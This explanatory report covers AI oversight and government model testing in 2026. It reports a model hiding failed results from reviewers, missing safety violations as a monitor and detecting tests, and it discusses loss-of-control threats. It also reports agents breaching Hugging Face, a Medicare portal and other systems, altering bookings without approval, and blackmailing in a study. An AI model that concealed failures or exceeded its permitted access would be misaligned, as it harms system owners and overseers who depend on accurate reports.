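On Saturday 28 November 2026, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about what they were seeing in their research. De Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter the next day. Burnham asked AISI to publish it on the Monday, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs.

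The letter combines descriptions of what AISI and the companies have already seen with forecasts, which AISI is far less sure of.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two figures about AI building AI. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

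The OpenAI figure is hard to interpret. It compares the value of the agents' usage with researchers' pay, which is a poor measure of how much either contributed. It also leaves out shares, which can be a large part of what AI researchers earn, and this makes the agents look more important.

Anthropic's figure is more striking because it grew at least 26-fold in six months. That rate should not be extrapolated, because it would have had AI leading all of the company's research by about mid-November, before AISI wrote the letter. Growth presumably slows as companies hand over the easier work and keep the harder decisions. Leading a quarter of the work is also far from recursive self-improvement, in which no humans are involved. Still, the change since February is large, and even slower growth could leave people with a small share of the work within a year or two.

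AISI's other observations come from testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers. AISI also had the model review transcripts containing known safety violations. The model missed the violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

The reviewer did no better even with more information, possibly because the reasoning contained plausible excuses and the reviewer accepted them. Whatever the cause, the result is bad news for using AI models to check one another, which companies want to do because humans cannot read everything that thousands of agents write.

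Repeated checks would help if the misses were random. An agent that broke the rules three times would then have a less than 1% chance of going unnoticed all three times at the lower miss rate, and about a 13% chance at the higher one. But the true chances are likely to be higher, because a reviewer that accepts an excuse once will probably accept it again.

GPT-6.2 Astra identified 85% of runs as possible tests. This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret, because it might act differently when it detects no sign of a test. Its bad behaviour is easier to interpret, because there is little reason to expect a model that hides its failures even during a suspected test to be more honest outside one.

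De Zoete and Burnikell also told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This is true, but it sets a high standard. Engineers cannot guarantee that a car's brakes will always work either, but people drive because failures are rare and well understood. AISI's more important point is that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute described current methods as having "significant limitations".

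As AI systems do more of the work of developing AI, progress could speed up while people's ability to monitor the systems weakens. AISI's directors therefore believe that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, with potentially serious harm, though they "remain highly uncertain". They gave no probability or date. "Could" does not appear on the probability yardstick, so a reader cannot tell whether they meant a 10% chance or a 60% one.

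The letter also describes a less dramatic mechanism than an escape. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, which McCallum's speech had prompted, separated active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system deceives or undermines its operators. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or complicated, they trust it too much, or their competitors have already automated the same work. A laboratory that lets AI lead more of its research each month, and uses AI to check the results, could lose control passively even if no model tried to take it.

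### How the wording hardened

In the letter, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact. He described the danger more firmly than AISI's directors had, and Metreweli was even firmer a few days later.

| Date | Speaker | What they said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | McCallum | Autonomous systems "may" evade control in future |
| October 2026 | McCallum | AI is a risk in itself |
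| 29 November 2026 | De Zoete and Burnikell | Capabilities "could" outpace oversight, but this is "highly uncertain" |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | The world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| 5 December 2026 | Metreweli | Recursive self-improvement is "imminent" |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Burnham. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also reports him as saying only that it "looks like we could be approaching" a point where AI development needs little or no human involvement. The firmer phrase comes from his prepared quotation, which newspapers were more likely to print, though Woollacott (2026) kept the "could" in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

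Metreweli's use of "imminent" is harder to explain. MI6 may have secret information about what AI laboratories abroad are doing, or she may have wanted a stronger word for a speech. AISI, which tests the models, had used much more careful wording six days earlier. AISI's wording is the better guide until somebody publishes a reason for the difference.

### The case for doubt

According to the Lords Library, experts agreed at the start of 2026 that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Some systems had shown "rudimentary versions" of the abilities they would need, but nobody knew how quickly those abilities would improve or whether the systems would use them. Experts therefore disagreed about when active loss of control would become a serious risk, and some doubted that it ever would. The harm would also depend on what the system was connected to, ranging from a nuisance for an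 agent that books meeting rooms to a possible catastrophe for one that runs weapons.

Much of the evidence at the time also came from artificial scenarios. In one study that the Library cites, models given harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information, but the company was fictional and the researchers deliberately put the models under stress. A sceptic could reasonably say that the study showed only how models behave in an invented scenario.

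The incidents of 2026 weaken that objection, because the websites and victims were real, but they do not remove it. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan argues that people who predict disaster are wrong and that there are limits to what the rogue-agent incidents showed. AISI's July incident gives this view some support, because staff had switched off safety filters, given the agents internet access and set them a hacking task. One could call that a badly run experiment that better containment would fix.

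But the people running these experiments were among the most careful in the field. If AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all failed to contain their agents in the space of a few months, an ordinary company that uses one to handle its invoices is unlikely to do better. Developers should build better containment, which would help, but it would have to keep improving as the models do. GPT-6.2 Astra has just defeated a network that specialists spent five months securing.

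Sceptics can also point out that AISI, which exists to study dangerous AI, gains money and influence when ministers are frightened. The government's recent Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI. This is a good reason for others to check AISI's results, but a weaker reason to dismiss them, because AISI included its doubts in the letter and OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, had said something similar in September.

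Dhar and Sedoc accept much of AISI's diagnosis but reject the idea that a technical solution will come. They have spent several years building a system of cooperating AI agents that values companies' shares, and they think it practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology. They would rather use laws and company monitoring to control how people use AI and to deal with the consequences.

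A rule about use would protect the public from many ordinary harms, such as a bank letting an unreliable AI agent decide who gets a loan. It would do less about the incidents that alarmed AISI, which involved developers and testers working with models in their own organisations, often before any customer had used them. To address those, the rule would have to cover what an AI company does inside its own laboratory, the part of the business governments can see least, including how much of its research it hands over to AI.

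## The United States tests models and falls out with a supplier

The US government can find out more about American AI laboratories than Britain can. Since 2024 it has involved the agencies that deal with nuclear weapons, intelligence and cyber defence in its model testing. For much of 2026 it was testing Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court.

### From the 2024 memorandum to CAISI

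The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency best known for measurement. In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. Its scientists could design a fair test, but few could have judged whether a model's answer about a nuclear warhead was correct.

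In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called for the whole of government to work on AI safety. The US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November, and NIST (2024) described it as a way to carry out the memorandum. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the closest American equivalent of GCHQ. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories joined, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

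MeriTalk reported that the taskforce would test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, threats to infrastructure, and conventional military uses. Loss of control was not listed, although the list ended with "and more". AISI, by contrast, has tested since its early days whether models can copy themselves or deceive people.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the new mandate, which kept the work on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also assess how the US was doing in the international AI race and how widely people were adopting foreign systems.

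CAISI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. AISI changed its name in the same year but took on no such duty. If Parliament passed a law requiring American companies to give AISI their models, CAISI, which is AISI's closest partner in testing, might have to argue against it.

NIST's centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its published evaluations of Chinese models still carry the name CAISI. Under its current mission, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks". Other agencies have taken over much of the secret work.

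### The agreements and the order of June 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, much as they do for AISI. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through TRAINS.

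CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not signed an agreement in late June, while the White House was publicly urging it to.

On 2 June, Trump gave the security agencies a larger role with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires the NSA and other agencies to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

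The wording gives the government a model 30 days before trusted partners, who get it before the public, so the government may have it for considerably longer than a month before ordinary customers do. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough for many tests, since AISI ran its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra in four, but it leaves little time to design a new test for an unexpected ability.

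The order's definition of a covered model also depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The order does not name the Energy Department, so the department's nuclear experts have to contribute mainly through TRAINS and their own partnerships with companies.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. But it leaves the government's other powers unchanged, and officials used some of them that same month. The Commerce Department issued what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called a rare directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Journal. Anthropic withdrew both models days after launching them.

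Officials then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. OpenAI was not entirely free to refuse, because the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market. It agreed, but said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as teiss reported.

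On 4 August the White House showed leading companies the finished testing framework, and they agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters, including Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Companies reportedly have to submit a model that is nearly ready to launch. Testers hold it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access during the review.

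That last restriction could matter for loss of control. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, often for months, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer were partly running on one. Limiting staff access for 30 days would reduce this risk for a while, but it would come too late to prevent an accident earlier in development, since the company has probably been using a model nearly ready to launch for some time.

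Nolan's sources also said that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials, but the government has no easy way to make a Chinese company submit one. American companies that release open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

Critics dislike the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, fears that officials are creating a licensing system in secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to take charge and is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give one that role.

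In August, Defense One (2026) could not confirm that companies had started submitting models through the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some kind of review was operating by late September, when the White House asked companies not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them.

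At the end of that month, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, this one on the companies' own checks. Under the agreement, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

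As of late 2026, no federal rule requires a company to let the government test its model before release. CAISI runs the unclassified tests and is the companies' main contact. The NSA controls the classified cyber tests and the list of covered models, and the Energy Department provides nuclear knowledge that nobody else has.

### A nuclear filter built with a weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Its partnership with Anthropic is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace how secret knowledge ended up in a commercial AI product.

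Anthropic could see what people asked its Claude models but did not know which nuclear questions were dangerous, because much of that knowledge is classified. The NNSA knew, but it could not give a private company a list of weapons secrets to block.

In 2024, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) attacked Claude in a secure environment to see what it would reveal, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Anthropic and the NNSA had also spent over a year looking for safe ways to use Claude in top-secret settings.

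They then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or concerning. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation is heading towards weapons, and Anthropic used the list to develop the classifier. The partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts rather than customers' real conversations, and NNSA experts checked whether it had labelled the prompts correctly.

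The indicators let Anthropic's engineers learn what to look for without seeing a weapon design, just as a customs officer can learn which combinations of goods to stop without learning how to build a bomb.

The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing. Anthropic has deployed it on Claude traffic and reports good early results. The company also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

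An accuracy of 96% on about 300 prompts means roughly a dozen mistakes. How serious these are depends on whether the classifier missed dangerous questions or flagged innocent ones. False alarms matter more in real use than in the test, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or simply curious. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, so somebody would still have to review the flags. An artificial test also cannot show how well the classifier would detect a spy who spreads questions over several weeks and accounts.

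Even so, a tool like this can make Claude harder to misuse, and Anthropic could not have checked it properly without the NNSA. The tool cannot prevent misuse of open-weight models, because their users can remove any filter.

### What CAISI has found about Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are its most visible work. Most of these models are open, so CAISI can test them without their makers' permission. It can also publish the results without upsetting an American company.

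CAISI compares models using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to mark school tests. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. A model that solves difficult tasks therefore gets more credit than one that solves the same number of easy ones. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model had an even chance at a task, the stronger one would solve it about 91% of the time.

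In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. It was then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, did better. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. That puts it about six months behind the best American models overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

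GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyber attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But it seemed harder than other Chinese open models to trick with prompts or to hijack while working as an agent.

Besides the simulated company network, the joint test of Kimi K3 in July included an exercise on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in V8 and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The score gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, and Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

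Such results call for careful reading. CAISI's mission includes keeping the US dominant in international standards, so it has an interest in Chinese models looking weak or unsafe. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on the V8 exercise alone because the way the model was hosted ruled out more tests, so the testers gave the rating a wider margin of error. For GLM-5.2, CAISI relied partly on results the developer had published, and companies usually choose such results to make themselves look good.

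In an evaluation from December 2025, NIST (2025) included an openly political measure, a "CCP alignment score", which is the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. The score would be useful to a government department choosing a model to summarise news from Taiwan. But it does not measure whether the model can help somebody break into a hospital's computer systems, and readers could easily confuse the two results because they appear in the same series. CAISI also enlarged its set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek.

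The cyber results are better supported, because AISI's separate tests on short cyber tasks put GLM-5.2 about as far behind as CAISI's did. AISI found a smaller lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro than CAISI's eight months, but CAISI was measuring general ability. CAISI also reported that anyone could download a model in June with the cyber abilities of February's leading models, which an agency trying to reassure Congress would be unlikely to publish.

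### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They later fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

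In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stops contractors from using it on defence work. The government normally reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. Its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026), records that the company did not receive one key document, a "Determination" dated 3 March, until 19 March. By then it had already filed its challenge in Washington. The two cases have so far had opposite results.

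| | Case in California | Case in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on supply chains for federal purchasing |
| Spring 2026 | Judge Rita Lin blocks the label on 26 March | Appeal judges refuse to pause the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, late August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

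The California court found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government told the Washington judges this finding was irrelevant to their case, because the two labels were "distinct agency actions" under different laws.

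The Washington judges had already shown some sympathy for the government in April, when they refused to pause the label. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the Pentagon had enough reason to see a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

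Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a serious argument because nobody can reliably find out what a model's maker has trained it to refuse, whereas engineers can take a missile apart to inspect it. The supplier can also change the model with every update.

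There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the government but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons. A country at war would not want its suppliers to decide which lawful orders its forces can carry out.

Anthropic's lawyers did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. At the hearing in May, they said the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs, and that Hegseth was legally required to try milder measures before using such a damaging label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also warned that every federal contractor would be at risk if the government could treat disagreement as a danger.

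The fear of hidden tampering also fits the facts rather badly. Anthropic asked for its limits openly, during negotiations, and a company planning to sabotage its customer in secret would be unlikely to do that. Models from OpenAI, Google and every other supplier are just as hard to inspect, whatever those companies have agreed to in a contract. If that difficulty were the real reason for the label, the Pentagon would need some way to check all of them.

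The majority only had to find that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to worry that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. Courts also usually defer to governments on national security, so the ruling is weaker evidence about Anthropic's behaviour than the label suggests. The two decisions are compatible in law, since a government can have an acceptable reason under one statute and an illegal motive under another. It is harder to believe that the same officials, using the two laws a few days apart, were retaliating with one and only managing risk with the other.

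The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Full appeals courts grant few such requests. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

### When the tester is also a customer and an opponent

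Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. In April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing the company's Mythos model despite the label, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May a CAISI spokesperson called the company's testing agreement "ongoing", Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after Anthropic lost its appeal.

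The testing continued despite a bitter lawsuit, which could be good news for evaluation partnerships, but Anthropic's cooperation is little evidence of how much it trusted the testers. Both sides evidently had reasons to continue. The government needed to know what Mythos could do to its networks, regardless of who made it. Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously, and after the Commerce Department's directive in June, it also knew that the government could stop it from selling a model.

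Testing depends on a company telling testers things they would not find by themselves. If an Anthropic engineer explained to the NSA how the company trains Claude to refuse certain requests, the explanation would help testers judge the safeguards. A Pentagon lawyer could also present it as proof that Anthropic can make Claude refuse military work, which was the government's central claim. There is no public evidence that anyone passed information from testers to lawyers in this way, but a careful company would still worry about it.

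The June order requires suitable protection for companies' secrets, including limits on how the government uses what it receives. But under a standard clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that wanted legally binding protection would need a separate contract.

The government's role as a customer can also distort testing. NIST says CAISI has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. The government ought to test what it buys, but a company has a reason to show testers its model at its best when a large sale is at stake, and less reason to help at all once it has lost the sale. Officials who rely on a model may not welcome a report that it is unsafe.

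The partnerships probably survived partly because they were with departments other than the Pentagon. CAISI is in Commerce and the NNSA is in Energy, so Anthropic could work with both while suing the Pentagon. The June order weakens this separation by letting the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Trahan's proposed civilian agency would restore some of it, but would still need the NSA's help to understand the most serious cyber threats.

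The UK has less of this problem, mainly because it has less power. AISI cannot block a model's release, and losing British government contracts would hurt an American developer far less than losing the Pentagon's, so a company risks little by being frank with AISI. That could change. AISI now sits beside a taskforce that promotes the use of AI in government, which brings it closer to the government's role as a customer. If ministers accepted the Commons business committee's proposal for a power to restrict or halt models, Britain could also become an opponent of developers. The American experience strengthens the case for keeping AISI's testers separate from whoever holds that power.

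Separation within the British government would solve only part of the problem, because AISI shares findings with allied governments. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon has to consider that what it tells AISI's testers may reach the US government. AISI could reassure companies by agreeing in writing what it will pass on and for what purpose. Such an agreement might be hard to negotiate with an ally that can cut off AISI's access to models.

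## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 and the work of other allies

On 22 June 2026, while it was keeping two Anthropic models from foreign users, the US government joined its four closest intelligence partners in a public warning about what such models could do. The warning, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), carried six signatures. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the joint statement as rare.

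| Country | Signatory | Agency | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
| Canada | Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) |
| New Zealand | Catriona Robinson | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) |
| UK | Richard Horne | National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ |
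| US | Nick Andersen | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security |
| US | David Imbordino | Cyber Security Directorate | National Security Agency (NSA) |

Every signatory except Andersen works for a signals intelligence agency. No domestic security service such as MI5 signed, nor did any of the institutes that test models. This may be why the statement deals only with people who use AI to attack. It never mentions AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, although MI5's head had publicly raised that danger eight months earlier.

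### What the agencies forecast and what they asked for

The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. Newspapers quoted their statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies wrote that AI was already letting less capable people mount attacks and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. They expected AI to improve defence "over time", which suggests they thought attackers would benefit sooner.

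It is unclear whether the agencies meant that within months models would surprise people, that the transformation would begin, or that it would be largely complete. They gave no probability or end date. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took them to mean that the public would have access to advanced hacking models within the year, but the statement contains no forecast about public access. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) is closer to the text in reporting that models could outsmart prevailing security know-how within months.

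The agencies addressed company boards and senior executives, and asked them for five things:

- connect fewer systems to the internet
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can log in to critical systems
- rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

They admitted that none of this was new. They also urged defenders to use AI because their adversaries already did. The American export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, which Mishcon de Reya dates from 12 to 30 June, were still in force that day. The five practical recommendations didn't require a frontier model, but a British or Australian company following the advice about AI could not have used the best tools.

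### From protecting AI to defending against it

Earlier joint guidance had treated AI mainly as something to protect. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 18 countries, including France, Germany and Japan. The guidelines are for people who build AI systems and cover design, development, deployment and maintenance. They aim to protect against attackers who might corrupt a model's training data, steal the model, or trick it into misbehaving.

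In April 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries followed with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that install a model made by someone else. It advised them to guard the model's weights, check the model for tampering and watch how people used it.

Unlike both earlier documents, the 2026 statement mattered even to companies that used no AI, because the danger was now that others might use AI to attack their old servers. The concern was not entirely new, since the NCSC was already forecasting AI-assisted attacks in January 2024, but by 2026 all five countries considered it urgent enough to raise with company boards.

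The agencies also kept working on the security of AI itself. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, ASD (2026) drew attention to the risks of AI agents. It issued another warning on 11 August about a much smaller case, in which an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) explained that the user had not approved this and that the agent could not undo it. With agents, the two kinds of advice begin to merge, because a company has to stop outsiders from hijacking its agent and also prevent the agent from doing damage on its own.

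ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* is more specific than the joint statement. It tells organisations to name one executive who will answer for the risk, and boards to accept occasional brief outages of internet services caused by hurried repairs, including the occasional faulty update. This addresses David Chismon's complaint that defenders get blamed for outages. Engineers can move faster if the board has agreed in advance to tolerate a few bad updates.

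The same guidance warns that attackers can chain several minor flaws to do serious harm. Many companies repair flaws in order of severity and leave the minor ones for months, so they may need to change how they prioritise repairs as well as how fast they make them.

### Whether it was months

The part of the forecast about finding flaws came true quickly. According to Martin, software makers issued patches at record rates between the warning and 22 September. Attacks had not risen comparably by then, and the NCSC did not report the increase in attacks that began in September until late November.

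That sequence is a reason not to judge such forecasts early. Someone checking in mid-November would have concluded that the agencies had been wrong about attacks, even though the rise had begun, because victims take time to notice intrusions and agencies then need time to see a pattern in their reports.

Attacks might also lag behind patches because, when a researcher finds a flaw first, the software's maker can fix it before criminals know about it. But attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, so after a summer of record patching, organisations that are slow to update have more published weaknesses. The warning may also have prevented some attacks by persuading people to update, which would make the forecast look less accurate than it was.

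ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings to organisations in a year, 80% more than before, according to its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, which The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) covered in October. These Australian figures do not help much, because they cover a financial year that ended on 30 June, only eight days after the joint statement. The number of warnings also depends partly on how hard ASD was looking.

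By early December, the agencies had proved right about the speed of change and the large number of newly found flaws. "Fundamentally transforming" was too strong a description of the attacks that had taken place, because that autumn's AI agents used familiar tools on known weaknesses. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence for the phrase, but it was a test rather than a real attack.

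The agencies may also have focused on the wrong source of risk. Martin reported that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. One OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system three days before the Five Eyes statement. ASD's Crowe could not have known about it when she signed the statement, because OpenAI had not told anyone in Australia.

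### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

The best public account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, also runs a website where anyone can look up Medicare statistics.

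OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get private data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare statistics site. (TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, as it still was in the United States.)

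The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. This was a serious weakness because a criminal might have used it to install malicious software.

"Hacked" is therefore a fair description, but the headline of SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) suggests that the agent got into patients' files. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said he believed no personal information had been accessed "at this stage". Much of the public evidence about what the agent accessed comes from OpenAI's own review.

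Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agents might also have compromised three other government systems. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed that a model had also taken unpublished fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation, and had taken actions the company did not intend.

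Nobody had told the agent to attack Australia, and it does not seem to have wanted anything except statistics.

### Ninety-two days to reach the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it sent an email at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

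Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They spent the next few days confirming that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

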